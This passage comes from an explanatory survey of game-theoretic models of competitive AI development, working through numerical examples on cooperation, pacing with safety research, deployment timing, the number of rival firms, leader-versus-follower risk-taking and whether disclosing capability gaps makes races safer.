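Even with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a country may hold back if its rival can see what it does and react. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and from then on both do.

In the first row of the RAND example, ignoring any profits made before AGI, a country that keeps its word can expect 6. If it accelerates, it can expect 7 if AGI arrives before the rival reacts, but only 5 if the rival reacts in time. When the two are equally likely, the average is 6 and cheating gains nothing. So restraint can last as long as the chance that AGI arrives before the rival reacts is below 50%. The rival's threat to accelerate in response is credible because, in this model, accelerating is always the best reply to a country that accelerates.

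Earnings from intermediate AI systems complicate this. A country that accelerates alone may earn more from them, which adds to the temptation to accelerate. But when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the long run matters most, and Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation can then last if two countries at the baseline pace earn more from these systems than two that accelerate. It is unclear whether they would. Faster development should usually bring more capable products to market sooner, though a careless race could also cause accidents and drive away customers.

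Askell and colleagues likewise expect companies to cooperate more easily over repeated dealings than in a single encounter, because each has a reason to build trust early and avoid retaliation. But they add that if AI progress is very rapid, the race becomes more like a one-round game.

### How much trust is enough?

A developer rarely knows what its rival will do. In the second row of the RAND example, the stag hunt, if a developer assigns probability *p* to its rival holding back, being careful has an expected payoff of 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and accelerating has one of 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Being careful is better only if *p* is above two-thirds, so a developer that sees a 60% chance of its rival holding back still has a higher expected payoff from accelerating.

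Askell and colleagues use this kind of comparison to identify five factors that favour cooperation, namely trust and the four payoffs. The table applies each factor to the same example.

| Factor | What it means | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | a higher estimate of the chance that the rival will cooperate | *p* rises; payoffs stay the same | 67% |
| Shared upside | mutual caution is worth more | 6 becomes 7 | 50% |
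| Low exposure | being careful alone is less costly | 1 becomes 2 | 50% |
| Low advantage | exploiting a careful rival gains less | 5 becomes 4 | 50% |
| Shared downside | mutual racing is worse | 3 becomes 2 | 50% |

A worse catastrophe changes several of these payoffs at once. If the shared harm in the RAND model rises from 3 to 10, the trust a country needs in its rival's caution before it is cautious itself falls from 67% to 20%. The trust needed never reaches zero, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too.

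In the prisoner's dilemma row, no amount of trust is enough, so one of the payoffs has to change first.

The factors affect one another. A company that shows it trusts a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and showing distrust can likewise make the rival distrustful. When the leading companies are nearly level, each gains more by exploiting the other's caution and knows that the other is tempted to do the same. A company that thinks the danger is small has less reason to cooperate, so a more worried rival has less reason to expect its cooperation, even if the rival is right about the danger.

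Companies that cooperate in this sense can agree on a level of safety work and still compete on research, products and price. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real cooperation comes in degrees, that companies may fall short without intending to, and that others may be unable to tell whether a company has kept an agreement. A company can therefore abandon its own restraint because it wrongly believes a rival has broken the agreement.

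### Keeping pace with safety research

In these games, the danger of racing stays constant, but in practice it should depend on how far AI is ahead of safety research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention.

In the pacing model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is its total progress so far. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard *λ*, the rate at which a disaster would strike. The hazard can increase with the distance above the threshold, but the results are easiest to see when it is constant.

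Each firm's profits depend on both firms' capabilities. A firm that races increases its own profits at a rate *α*, while a rival that races reduces them at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, each firm's profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*. If both instead advance at speed *g*, which keeps them exactly on the threshold, each firm's profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*) and there is no danger.

With a discount rate *r*, a profit of 1 per year that grows at rate *x* has a present value of 1/(*r* − *x*). A constant hazard works like extra discounting, because each future profit is less likely to arrive. If both firms start on the threshold, each firm's expected profits are worth

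pacing together: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing together: 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) is no greater than *r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*), which simplifies to

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The left-hand side is the danger the firms avoid when both slow down, and the right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up. The discount rate cancels out.

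For example, suppose *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.3, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3 per year. Profits grow at 20% a year if both firms race and at 10% if both pace. Pacing pays more if the hazard is above 0.10, which is about a 9.5% chance of disaster in the first year.

| Hazard *λ* per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | racing only |
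| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | pacing only |

So far we know only which outcome the firms would choose if they chose together. Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by speeding up alone. In the basic model, this requires the same minimum hazard, but for a different reason. Each firm observes the other's capability at once, and a firm that falls behind races to catch up. A firm that breaks away gains no real lead and ends up in a joint race, which at a hazard of 0.15 is worth 4, compared with 5 for pacing. Below the minimum hazard, a firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to keep pacing.

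Racing can also be an equilibrium until the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.25 in the example. Suppose a firm with a small lead is on the safety threshold and its rival will always race. If the leader slows down for a moment to keep to the threshold, it avoids the hazard *λ* but gives up growth at the rate (1 − *g*)*α*. When both firms slow down, each gets some of that growth back because its rival takes less of its business. A firm that slows down alone gets none back, so the hazard must be larger to make slowing down worthwhile.

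Between 0.10 and 0.25, a firm paces if it expects its rival to pace and races if it expects its rival to race. Above 0.25, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Even then, whether the firms pace depends on where they start. A pause leaves existing systems in place, so if those systems are already above the threshold, the danger continues until safety research catches up. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, pausing together is worth less than racing on if catching up would take more than about a year. Firms that would have paced at the start can therefore get so far past the threshold that they prefer to keep racing.

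Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall from 0.10 to 0.04 and from 0.25 to 0.10, and a hazard of 0.15 now rules out unconditional racing. The effect is weaker when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

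#### Why hidden capabilities weaken pacing

AI companies use some of their systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may not see a breakthrough until months later. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't observe the capability, and it doesn't affect profits or danger. A firm that secretly races during a lag of *L* years builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

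In the example, if the hazard is 0.15, the formula implies that pacing remains an equilibrium with a lag of up to about 22 months. If the hazard is 0.11, just above the minimum, the longest tolerable lag is about 4 months. Pacing is then worth only slightly more than racing, so even a small secret lead makes cheating worthwhile. If the hazard is at least 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because a firm would not want to race ahead even if its rival never punished it. However, racing together is also an equilibrium at every lag, so the firms could still end up racing.

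Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company. This commitment makes cheating less profitable, so each firm's promise is more believable.

In the model, both firms clearly see the same safety threshold. Real developers disagree about what they can handle safely, so two firms could each stay within their own idea of the threshold and conclude that the other was racing. Transparency about capabilities would not settle that dispute. The threshold in the model also rises by itself, so neither firm can choose to do more or less safety research. A firm that could leave this research to its rival would have another way to take advantage of the rival's restraint.

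### Fear of missing out, and waiting for each other

A disaster in that model permanently ends both firms' profits. Choi and colleagues study harm that a firm can survive. If a product turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for some of the damage. Their model has two periods, and each of two firms either deploys in the first or tests privately and decides in the second whether to deploy. A firm that deploys alone in the first period keeps more than half of the market if its product is safe and the other firm joins later.

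Suppose the firms' products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with equal probability. The whole market is worth 100 per period, and selling an unsafe product to the whole market loses 120. Testing is perfect, so a firm that waits learns whether its product is safe without harming anyone. Deploying immediately loses 10 on average in the first period, so a firm would do so only to win a larger market share later. The result depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps.

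| Share kept by an early firm | Both wait | Deploying alone | Left behind | Both deploy | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 20 | both wait |
| 65% | 25 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 20 | both wait, or both deploy |
| 75% | 25 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 20 | both deploy |

At 75% the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 55% each should wait whatever the other does. At 65% they are in a stag hunt, where each deploys early if it expects the other to. If both expect this, both deploy early and earn 20 each, although they would have earned 25 each if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

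The rival's decision matters because two firms that deploy together divide the market, and with it the expected loss. A firm that deploys alone loses 10 in the first period to gain a later advantage of 7.5. If its rival is deploying anyway, a firm that joins it loses only 5 and prevents the rival from getting that advantage. This assumes that a firm with half the market bears half the cost of an unsafe product, which seems reasonable for faults that harm individual customers. If each unsafe product cost its maker 120 regardless of sales, deploying alongside a rival in the 65% case would be worth −10 and waiting would be worth 17.5, so the fear of missing out would no longer justify early deployment.

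In this model, a race to the bottom is more likely when the products are more similar. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that enters the market early is more likely to face a competitor later and gains more from having secured its customers first.

But similarity also lets a firm learn from its rival's mistakes. Suppose testing now detects only 75% of unsafe products, an unsafe product costs 150, and the firm that deploys first keeps 55% of the market. Each firm can expect 12.5 if both deploy at once, but only 8.6 if both wait, because their tests may miss a fault. If only one waits, it can expect 22.5, because it sees whether its rival's product is safe before deploying its own, while the rival can expect 2.5. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait, even though both could expect to earn more by deploying at once.

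Which effect dominates depends largely on what a firm can learn without deploying. When a firm can learn more from its own tests than from its rival's experience, it has little reason to let the rival go first, and the rival's early deployment makes it more eager to deploy as well. When its tests are poor and the products are similar, it prefers to wait and learn from the rival's deployment. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the typical problem shifts from deploying too early to waiting too long as products become more likely to be unsafe. Waiting too long stops being the problem when the risk is so high that no firm would deploy early even if the two coordinated.

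The firms wait "too long" in the sense that the delay lowers their combined profits, which don't count any harm the firms do not pay for. Choi and colleagues show that when this wider harm is large, society is usually better off if neither firm deploys in the first period. Two firms that each wait, out of self-interest, for the other to deploy first may then be doing what the public would want.

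## How much of the danger comes from the contest to be first?

A developer that judges the danger correctly may still hurry because it is impatient, because it bears only part of the danger it creates, or because there is a prize for arriving first. The prize exists only in a race. An impatient developer values a dollar today more than a dollar next year, whether or not it has rivals. The danger a developer imposes on others, called the hazard externality, also exists without rivals, but in a race part of it falls on the rivals.

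If developers hurry mainly to beat each other, reducing the advantage of being first would slow them down. It would help much less if they hurry mainly because others bear the harm.

Impatience matters least in recent models. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, it doesn't affect whether firms can sustain pacing when the hazard above the safety threshold is constant. When the hazard grows as capabilities move further past the threshold, patient firms find pacing easier to sustain because they give more weight to the larger dangers that come later.

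### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely once AGI exists, but delays AGI's arrival. The industry's total resources are fixed, so each firm has less when there are more of them, and it devotes a larger share of what it has to speed. Total spending on speed therefore rises and total spending on safety falls, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

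With enough firms, the danger becomes so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. Firms keep racing even when there are more of them than this critical number. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was still in the market, so it might as well stay and hope to win.

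Suppose, in a simple example that is not from the paper, that five equally matched firms are racing for a prize worth 1. There is a 60% chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 1 for every firm, including any that had dropped out. Even the winner can therefore expect only 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A firm that stays in the race has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it can expect 0.08 − 0.6 = −0.52. If it drops out and the danger stays the same, it can expect −0.6. Dropping out is better only if one firm's departure lowers the danger by more than 8 percentage points. If all five stopped, each would get 0, and a firm with no rivals could get 0 by stopping alone.

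The firms are in the same position as the two rivals in Tan's "suicide region", but the cause here is that there are too many firms.

When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on the critical number. Below it, catastrophe becomes less likely because firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Catastrophe becomes more likely when the number of firms is above it. If the danger depends only on how much the winner spends on safety, this means that firms in a crowded race spend the whole increase on speed and cut their safety spending as well. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer and a race between a few firms more dangerous. It is hard to tell whether today's handful of leading developers is above or below the critical number, because that depends on things that are difficult to measure, such as how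 much safety a given sum buys.

### The value of a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies all three reasons to hurry. In its model, three identical developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate the engineering work behind AI and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. Each chooses what share of it to spend on making its systems more capable, always spends another 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. At full speed, half the computing power goes to capability research and the period lasts 18 months.

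Using a system of a given capability creates some danger every month, and each step to a stronger system adds more. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. A slower developer therefore reaches each stage knowing more about safety, but spends longer there. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge reduces the danger by more than the extra time increases it. If safety research taught the developers nothing, delay would only prolong their exposure to the danger, and they would have no reason to slow down, even together.

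Gan uses the "value of a month" to mean how much one more month of delay reduces the danger. It is roughly the percentage by which the delay raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. When the three developers are moving at full speed, the value is 8.3%, so if they all took a month longer, their chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25% to about 27%. The value falls as the developers slow down, because there is less danger left to remove.

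How far the developers slow down depends on how much they lose from a month of delay. Suppose first that a common rule sets the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. Nobody loses ground to a rival, so a month of delay reduces the value of their profits by only 0.25%, because the profits arrive a month later. The developers keep slowing down until the benefit of another month has fallen to 0.25%.

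Now suppose that each developer chooses for itself, but a lottery determines who gets the prize. A developer that delays alone reduces only the danger from its own system, which is a third of the total. It gets a third of the value of each month of delay but still loses 0.25%, so it stops delaying when the value of a month falls to 0.75%.

Finally, suppose that the prize makes up half of each developer's expected payoff, and that arriving early improves the odds of winning it. A month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by a twentieth, from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which reduces its expected payoff by 2.5%. The loss from waiting itself brings the total to 2.75%. Because the developer still gets only a third of the benefit, it will delay only if the value of a month is above 8.3%.

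In general, racing developers stop slowing down when the value of a month is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning.

| Reasons to hurry | Value of a month at which they stop slowing down | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
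|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience only (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Impatience and shared danger | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Impatience and the contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| All three (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The common rule almost stops capability research, but the takeoff period becomes only about four times as long because computing power keeps doubling. After 69 months it has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the developers' entire computing power at the start. A less drastic rule achieves much less. If it is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

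### Removing the causes one at a time

Racing adds about 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe under the common rule. The share of this increase attributed to the contest depends on which change comes first. If the contest disappears while each developer still counts only a third of the danger it creates, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, and the contest seems to account for 91% of the increase. If each developer first has to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the increase.

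| Contest's share of the difference | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A developer that counts only a third of its danger behaves as if each month of delay were three times as bad. This raises the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75% without a contest, and from 2.75% to 8.3% with one. Neither cause alone comes close to producing the full race, so no single percentage is the contest's true contribution, and the average is only a convention.

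All these percentages refer to the difference between racing and the common rule. The common rule maximises the developers' combined earnings, so it ignores harm to the public. A rule that counted this harm could be stricter still.

### Does another rival make the race more dangerous?

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, additional teams usually, but not always, made the race more dangerous. Recent models also disagree about the effect of adding competitors. Gan finds a 53% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead finds that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* with two other researchers.

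Each player in Polborn's 2025 model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the most reckless player's choice affects the danger. Being more careful than the others would therefore weaken a player without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium they all choose the same level of restriction. Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, but there may be safer ones.

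Suppose that winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost, that the risk rises in proportion to looseness, and that being 1% looser than a single rival improves a player's odds by about 35%. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 42% with two players, 40% with three and 38% with five. (Polborn's formula gives 39% for three and 32% for five, but it rules out only small changes of strategy. At 32%, one of five players would gain by being 6% looser than the rest, which would almost triple its chance of winning.)

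A player that goes further than the others faces all the extra danger, because its own loss is just as bad no matter how many others share it. But the more rivals it has, the less likely a small gain in strength is to make it the winner. The result holds only if a player values winning no more than avoiding a catastrophe.

These models differ mainly in how a new rival affects the danger. In Gan's main version, the total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of developers. Adding a fourth developer therefore cuts each one's share from a third to a quarter, so each gains less by slowing down. Gan also tries a version in which every developer creates a fixed amount of danger. The incentive to hurry is then greatest with three developers and weaker with more, but the total danger still rises with each added developer, up to five, because each adds its own.

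In Polborn's model, a new developer adds danger only if it is more reckless than all the others. The model fits a danger that lies in the technology itself, such as the wartime fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, because if one bomb of a given size is safe, another of the same size is too. It fits AI less well if each developer could separately lose control of its own system, because each new developer would then add another chance of failure.

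Competition may help reduce everyday faults. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies firms that build products on other companies' AI models and bear some of the costs when those models are unsafe. It finds that competition among these firms generally raises investment in safety, but it deals with "lower-impact errors" rather than catastrophes.

### How much depends on the assumed numbers

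The order of the outcomes in Gan's model does not depend on the numbers chosen. As long as a month of delay is worth more when developers are moving faster, they will move faster than under a common rule if each bears only part of the danger, and faster still if there is a prize for being early. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* likewise finds that dividing an industry among more competitors shifts its resources from safety to speed. The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction.

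Gan infers the value of a head start from an assumption rather than measuring it. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and calculates that a month at that speed is worth 8.3%. Impatience and shared danger can account for 0.75 percentage points of this, so Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 to the contest and sets *κ* to match. The result is not absurd, since it implies that a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the prize 55% of the time. But if a head start were worth half as much, the chance of catastrophe under racing would be 49% instead of 75%.

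Gan's estimate of the contest's share would also include the effect of any other reason to hurry. For example, Gan assumes that developers discount the future at 3% a year. If they discounted it at about 33% a year, impatience and shared danger would explain the assumed speed without any contest. Gan also leaves out revenue earned during the takeoff period, which could speed developers up or slow them down. Better models earn more, but computing power taken from research can serve paying customers today.

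The figures for the danger are judgments too. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulating AI. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers "for the sake of example". It also suggests that strict safety rules could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of an initial 12-month pause and uses it to work out how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

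The contest's share depends heavily on that 75%. Here is the share when the contest is the first cause to go:

| Risk at full speed | Contest's share of the difference |
|---|---|
| 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 15% | 35% |
| 11.8% | 0% |

When the danger is smaller, slowing down achieves less, so a smaller prize for being first is enough to explain why developers race. If the danger from a full-speed takeoff is below 11.8%, impatience and shared danger alone would make them race at least as fast as Gan assumes. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff.

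Developers could move just as fast because they underestimate the risk. If Gan's developers thought the risk was 10% when it was really 75%, they would move this fast even with no prize for being first.

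## Who takes more risk, the leader or the follower?

The three developers in Gan's game start from the same position, as do the players in most of the games discussed so far. In a real race, one developer is usually ahead, and those behind can benefit from a gamble that would be worthless to the leader.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and each developer has one project left. A reliable approach takes exactly 12 months. A riskier one has a 30% chance of taking 6 months, a 40% chance of taking 12 and a 30% chance of taking 21. The riskier approach averages 12.9 months, so a developer with no rival would have little reason to choose it. The table shows the leader's chance of winning.

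| | Follower reliable | Follower risky |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reliable | 100% | 70% |
| Leader risky | 70% | 67% |

If both use the reliable approach, the follower is certain to lose. Gambling gives it a 30% chance of winning, and a long delay leaves it no worse off because it would have lost anyway. The leader gains nothing from winning by a wider margin and could lose the race through a delay, so it does better with the reliable approach whatever the follower does. If the lead were more than six months, the follower could not catch a leader using the reliable approach even with luck, so it would have no reason to gamble either.

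So far the only risk has been arriving late. Now suppose the risky approach is sometimes faster because it skips precautions, and that it can cause a catastrophe whoever wins. With the payoffs of the two-developer game and an enmity of 0.5, a follower that accepts defeat gets 0.5. If it gambles and there is no catastrophe, it has a 30% chance of getting 1 and otherwise gets 0.5, for an average of 0.65. It therefore gambles if the chance of catastrophe is below 23%. At an enmity of 0.2, it gambles only if that chance is below 7%. The leader would not take this gamble even if there were no chance of catastrophe.

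Economists have mostly studied the risk of arriving late. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) models an endless race in which each player chooses between a steady and an erratic way of advancing, and gives conditions under which the leader picks the steady one and the follower the erratic one. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) explains why. A leader that is far ahead already earns about as much as it can, so it has more to lose if the follower catches up than it can gain by pulling further away. The follower has more to gain by catching up than it can lose by falling further behind.

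In the 2000 paper, the gamble is the choice of research path. If two laboratories test the same material, they succeed or fail together, and the gap between them stays the same. The follower therefore tends to choose a different material, even if it is slightly less promising, while the leader tries to copy the follower. Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race in which the leading boat shadows the other. Because the follower is more often on the weaker path, the gap tends to widen.

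But leaders sometimes take risks too. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) finds that patient players avoid risk when far enough ahead and seek it when far enough behind, but it also identifies a condition under which both take risks while the gap is small. In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), players can quit. The follower gambles, however poor the return, until it is so far behind that it drops out. A larger prize keeps it in the contest, and therefore gambling, at wider gaps. The leader also gambles if the follower is close to quitting and the risky move is somewhat faster on average, because a lucky jump would end the contest and, with a large lead, an unlucky one probably would not let the follower catch up.

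People's actual behavior only partly fits this theory. *The Liability of Leading*, a study of champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, found that leaders tend to take excessive risks to stay in front. In Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment, however, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

### When the follower deploys too early

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies followers whose gambles endanger others, which a gamble on an unusual research direction need not do. In its model, two states compete for a military or political advantage, and each has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology its knowledge allows, and a state below level 3 has some chance of moving up one level. More powerful versions are more likely to win. But a state below level 3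 that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that deploys a weaker version it understands better. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe and always works, so a state would prefer to wait until it reaches that level if its rival will wait too.

Here is an example that follows the rules of the model, with invented numbers. The leader is at level 2, the follower is at level 1, and knowledge grows so slowly that neither can count on reaching level 3 in time. Each attempt at deployment has these possible results:

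| Version | Wins | Causes a catastrophe | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's most powerful | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Leader's weaker version | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Follower's only version | 30% | 20% | 50% |

If nothing happens, the race continues. If the leader and the follower both deploy in the same period, the more powerful version takes effect first, or a coin toss decides which does if they are equally powerful. The equilibrium depends on the enmity between the two competitors.

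| Enmity | Follower | Leader | Chance that the race ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | waits | deploys its weaker version | 4% |
| 0.4 | deploys | deploys its weaker version | 22% |
| 0.5 | deploys | deploys its most powerful version | 31% |

At an enmity of 0.3, the follower would rather lose than deploy something that causes a catastrophe in 40% of the cases where it has any effect, but at 0.4 the follower deploys it.

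The leader then has a reason to act early even if it does not care who wins. If it waited while the follower kept trying, the chance of catastrophe would be 40%. Deploying its weaker version cuts that to 22%, because the leader often wins before the follower does any damage. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader deploys its most powerful version instead. This raises the chance of catastrophe from 22% to 31%, but cuts the follower's chance of winning from 30% to 11%.

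If the follower caught up at this level of enmity, both states would have the weaker, better-understood version. In the safest equilibrium, both would use it, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%. So a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, provided the follower is hostile and its technology has a reasonable chance of working.

More generally, Stafford and colleagues find that the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the less advanced technology ends the race, by winning or causing a catastrophe. They prove this for cases where the less advanced technology carries little risk, the most powerful one carries moderate risk, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly.

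- When the product is at most twice the risk of the weaker version, everyone waits until the technology is safe. A tied state that waits has an even chance of losing, which costs it half the enmity. Deploying early is worthwhile only if the chance of settling the race, times that cost, exceeds the added risk.
- When the product is larger but still moderate, a follower waits, but would deploy if it drew level. Catching up makes the race more dangerous.
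- When the product is high, a follower deploys at once, and catching up makes the race safer.

A follower is therefore least dangerous when it is far behind, and becomes more dangerous once it is capable enough to have a chance of winning. Outsiders could in principle reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up or by helping the leader get too far ahead to be caught. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion from their results. They suggest that reducing hostility between the competitors may be better, because in their model more hostility never lowers the risk of catastrophe.

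These results describe the safest equilibrium, which rivals may not reach. In the example, two tied states with an enmity of 0.5 would both deploy their most powerful version if each expected the other to, and the chance of catastrophe would be 29% instead of 4%.

Partial improvements in safety can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if its risk of causing a catastrophe is below about 17% per attempt. Just above 17%, an equilibrium appears in which the follower waits. Lowering the risk from just above 17% to just below it would make a catastrophe more likely overall, because more states would use the dangerous version. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who are more likely to be using it already.

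Whether an AI developer in second place is dangerous depends on whether less advanced systems can cause a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races at full speed while the leader may pause to let it catch up. Their model assumes that danger comes only from the most advanced system, so the follower adds none while it is behind. Stafford and colleagues assume instead that a less advanced developer can cause a catastrophe with a less powerful system because it understands that system less well.

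### Does it help to know the gap?

Stafford and colleagues assume that each state can see how advanced the other is. In practice, a developer may not know whether it is slightly behind, far behind or ahead. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues is known for the result that a race is more dangerous when developers know where they stand relative to each other.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the 2013 model for two competitors but allow for luck. As before, a competitor's score is its capability minus its level of safety. One whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

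1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is 2, a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time. When *m* is 20, the same lead wins 88% of the time, and in the 2013 model, where any lead is enough, *m* is infinite. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology is a further step along a familiar path. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an illustration. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States went on to spend heavily on building a bomb.

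Suppose two developers learn that they are equally capable. Both choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. If one lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4. Balancing gain and loss as in the 2013 model gives, for an enmity of *e*,

*s* = 2/(*me*),

with a maximum of 1. The more decisive the race, the less safety survives between known equals. When the gap is large, there is no such simple formula, but we can solve the model's equations numerically. With an enmity of 0.9, they give these chances of catastrophe:

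| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Catastrophe if known to be equal | Catastrophe if known to be 0.8 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 6% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 24% |

Disclosure can therefore raise or lower the danger. If developers discover that they are far apart, the leader can be fairly careful and usually wins, but if they discover that they are close, they cut safety sharply. As decisiveness rises from 6 to 20, the danger grows from 63% to 89% when developers are equal and hardly changes when they are far apart.

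If each developer knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak developers, which suspect they are behind, cut their precautions and sometimes win. Their behaviour is less sensitive to decisiveness than that of developers that know they are equal. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is low, but can be more dangerous when it is high. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information becomes more dangerous above a decisiveness of about 6. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private information at any level of decisiveness.

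The result differs from the 2013 one mainly because a small lead no longer guarantees victory. Even in the 2013 model, private information was not always safer than public. For the enmity and range of capabilities in this example, that model's formulas give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the missile race of the 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal in the hope that the United States would give way. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly instead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this race, but the Soviet Union would have had to reveal the weakness it was trying to hide. A follower that benefits from seeming strong will not volunteer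 information that could calm its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose each of their four historical cases, including this one, to illustrate a prediction, so the cases do not test the model.

### Publishing capability results

These models imply that publishing capability results is safer when the results would show that rival AI developers are far apart, or when research is still so unpredictable that a small lead means little. Publishing is most dangerous when the leading developers are nearly level and everyone expects more of the same methods to produce the next advance.

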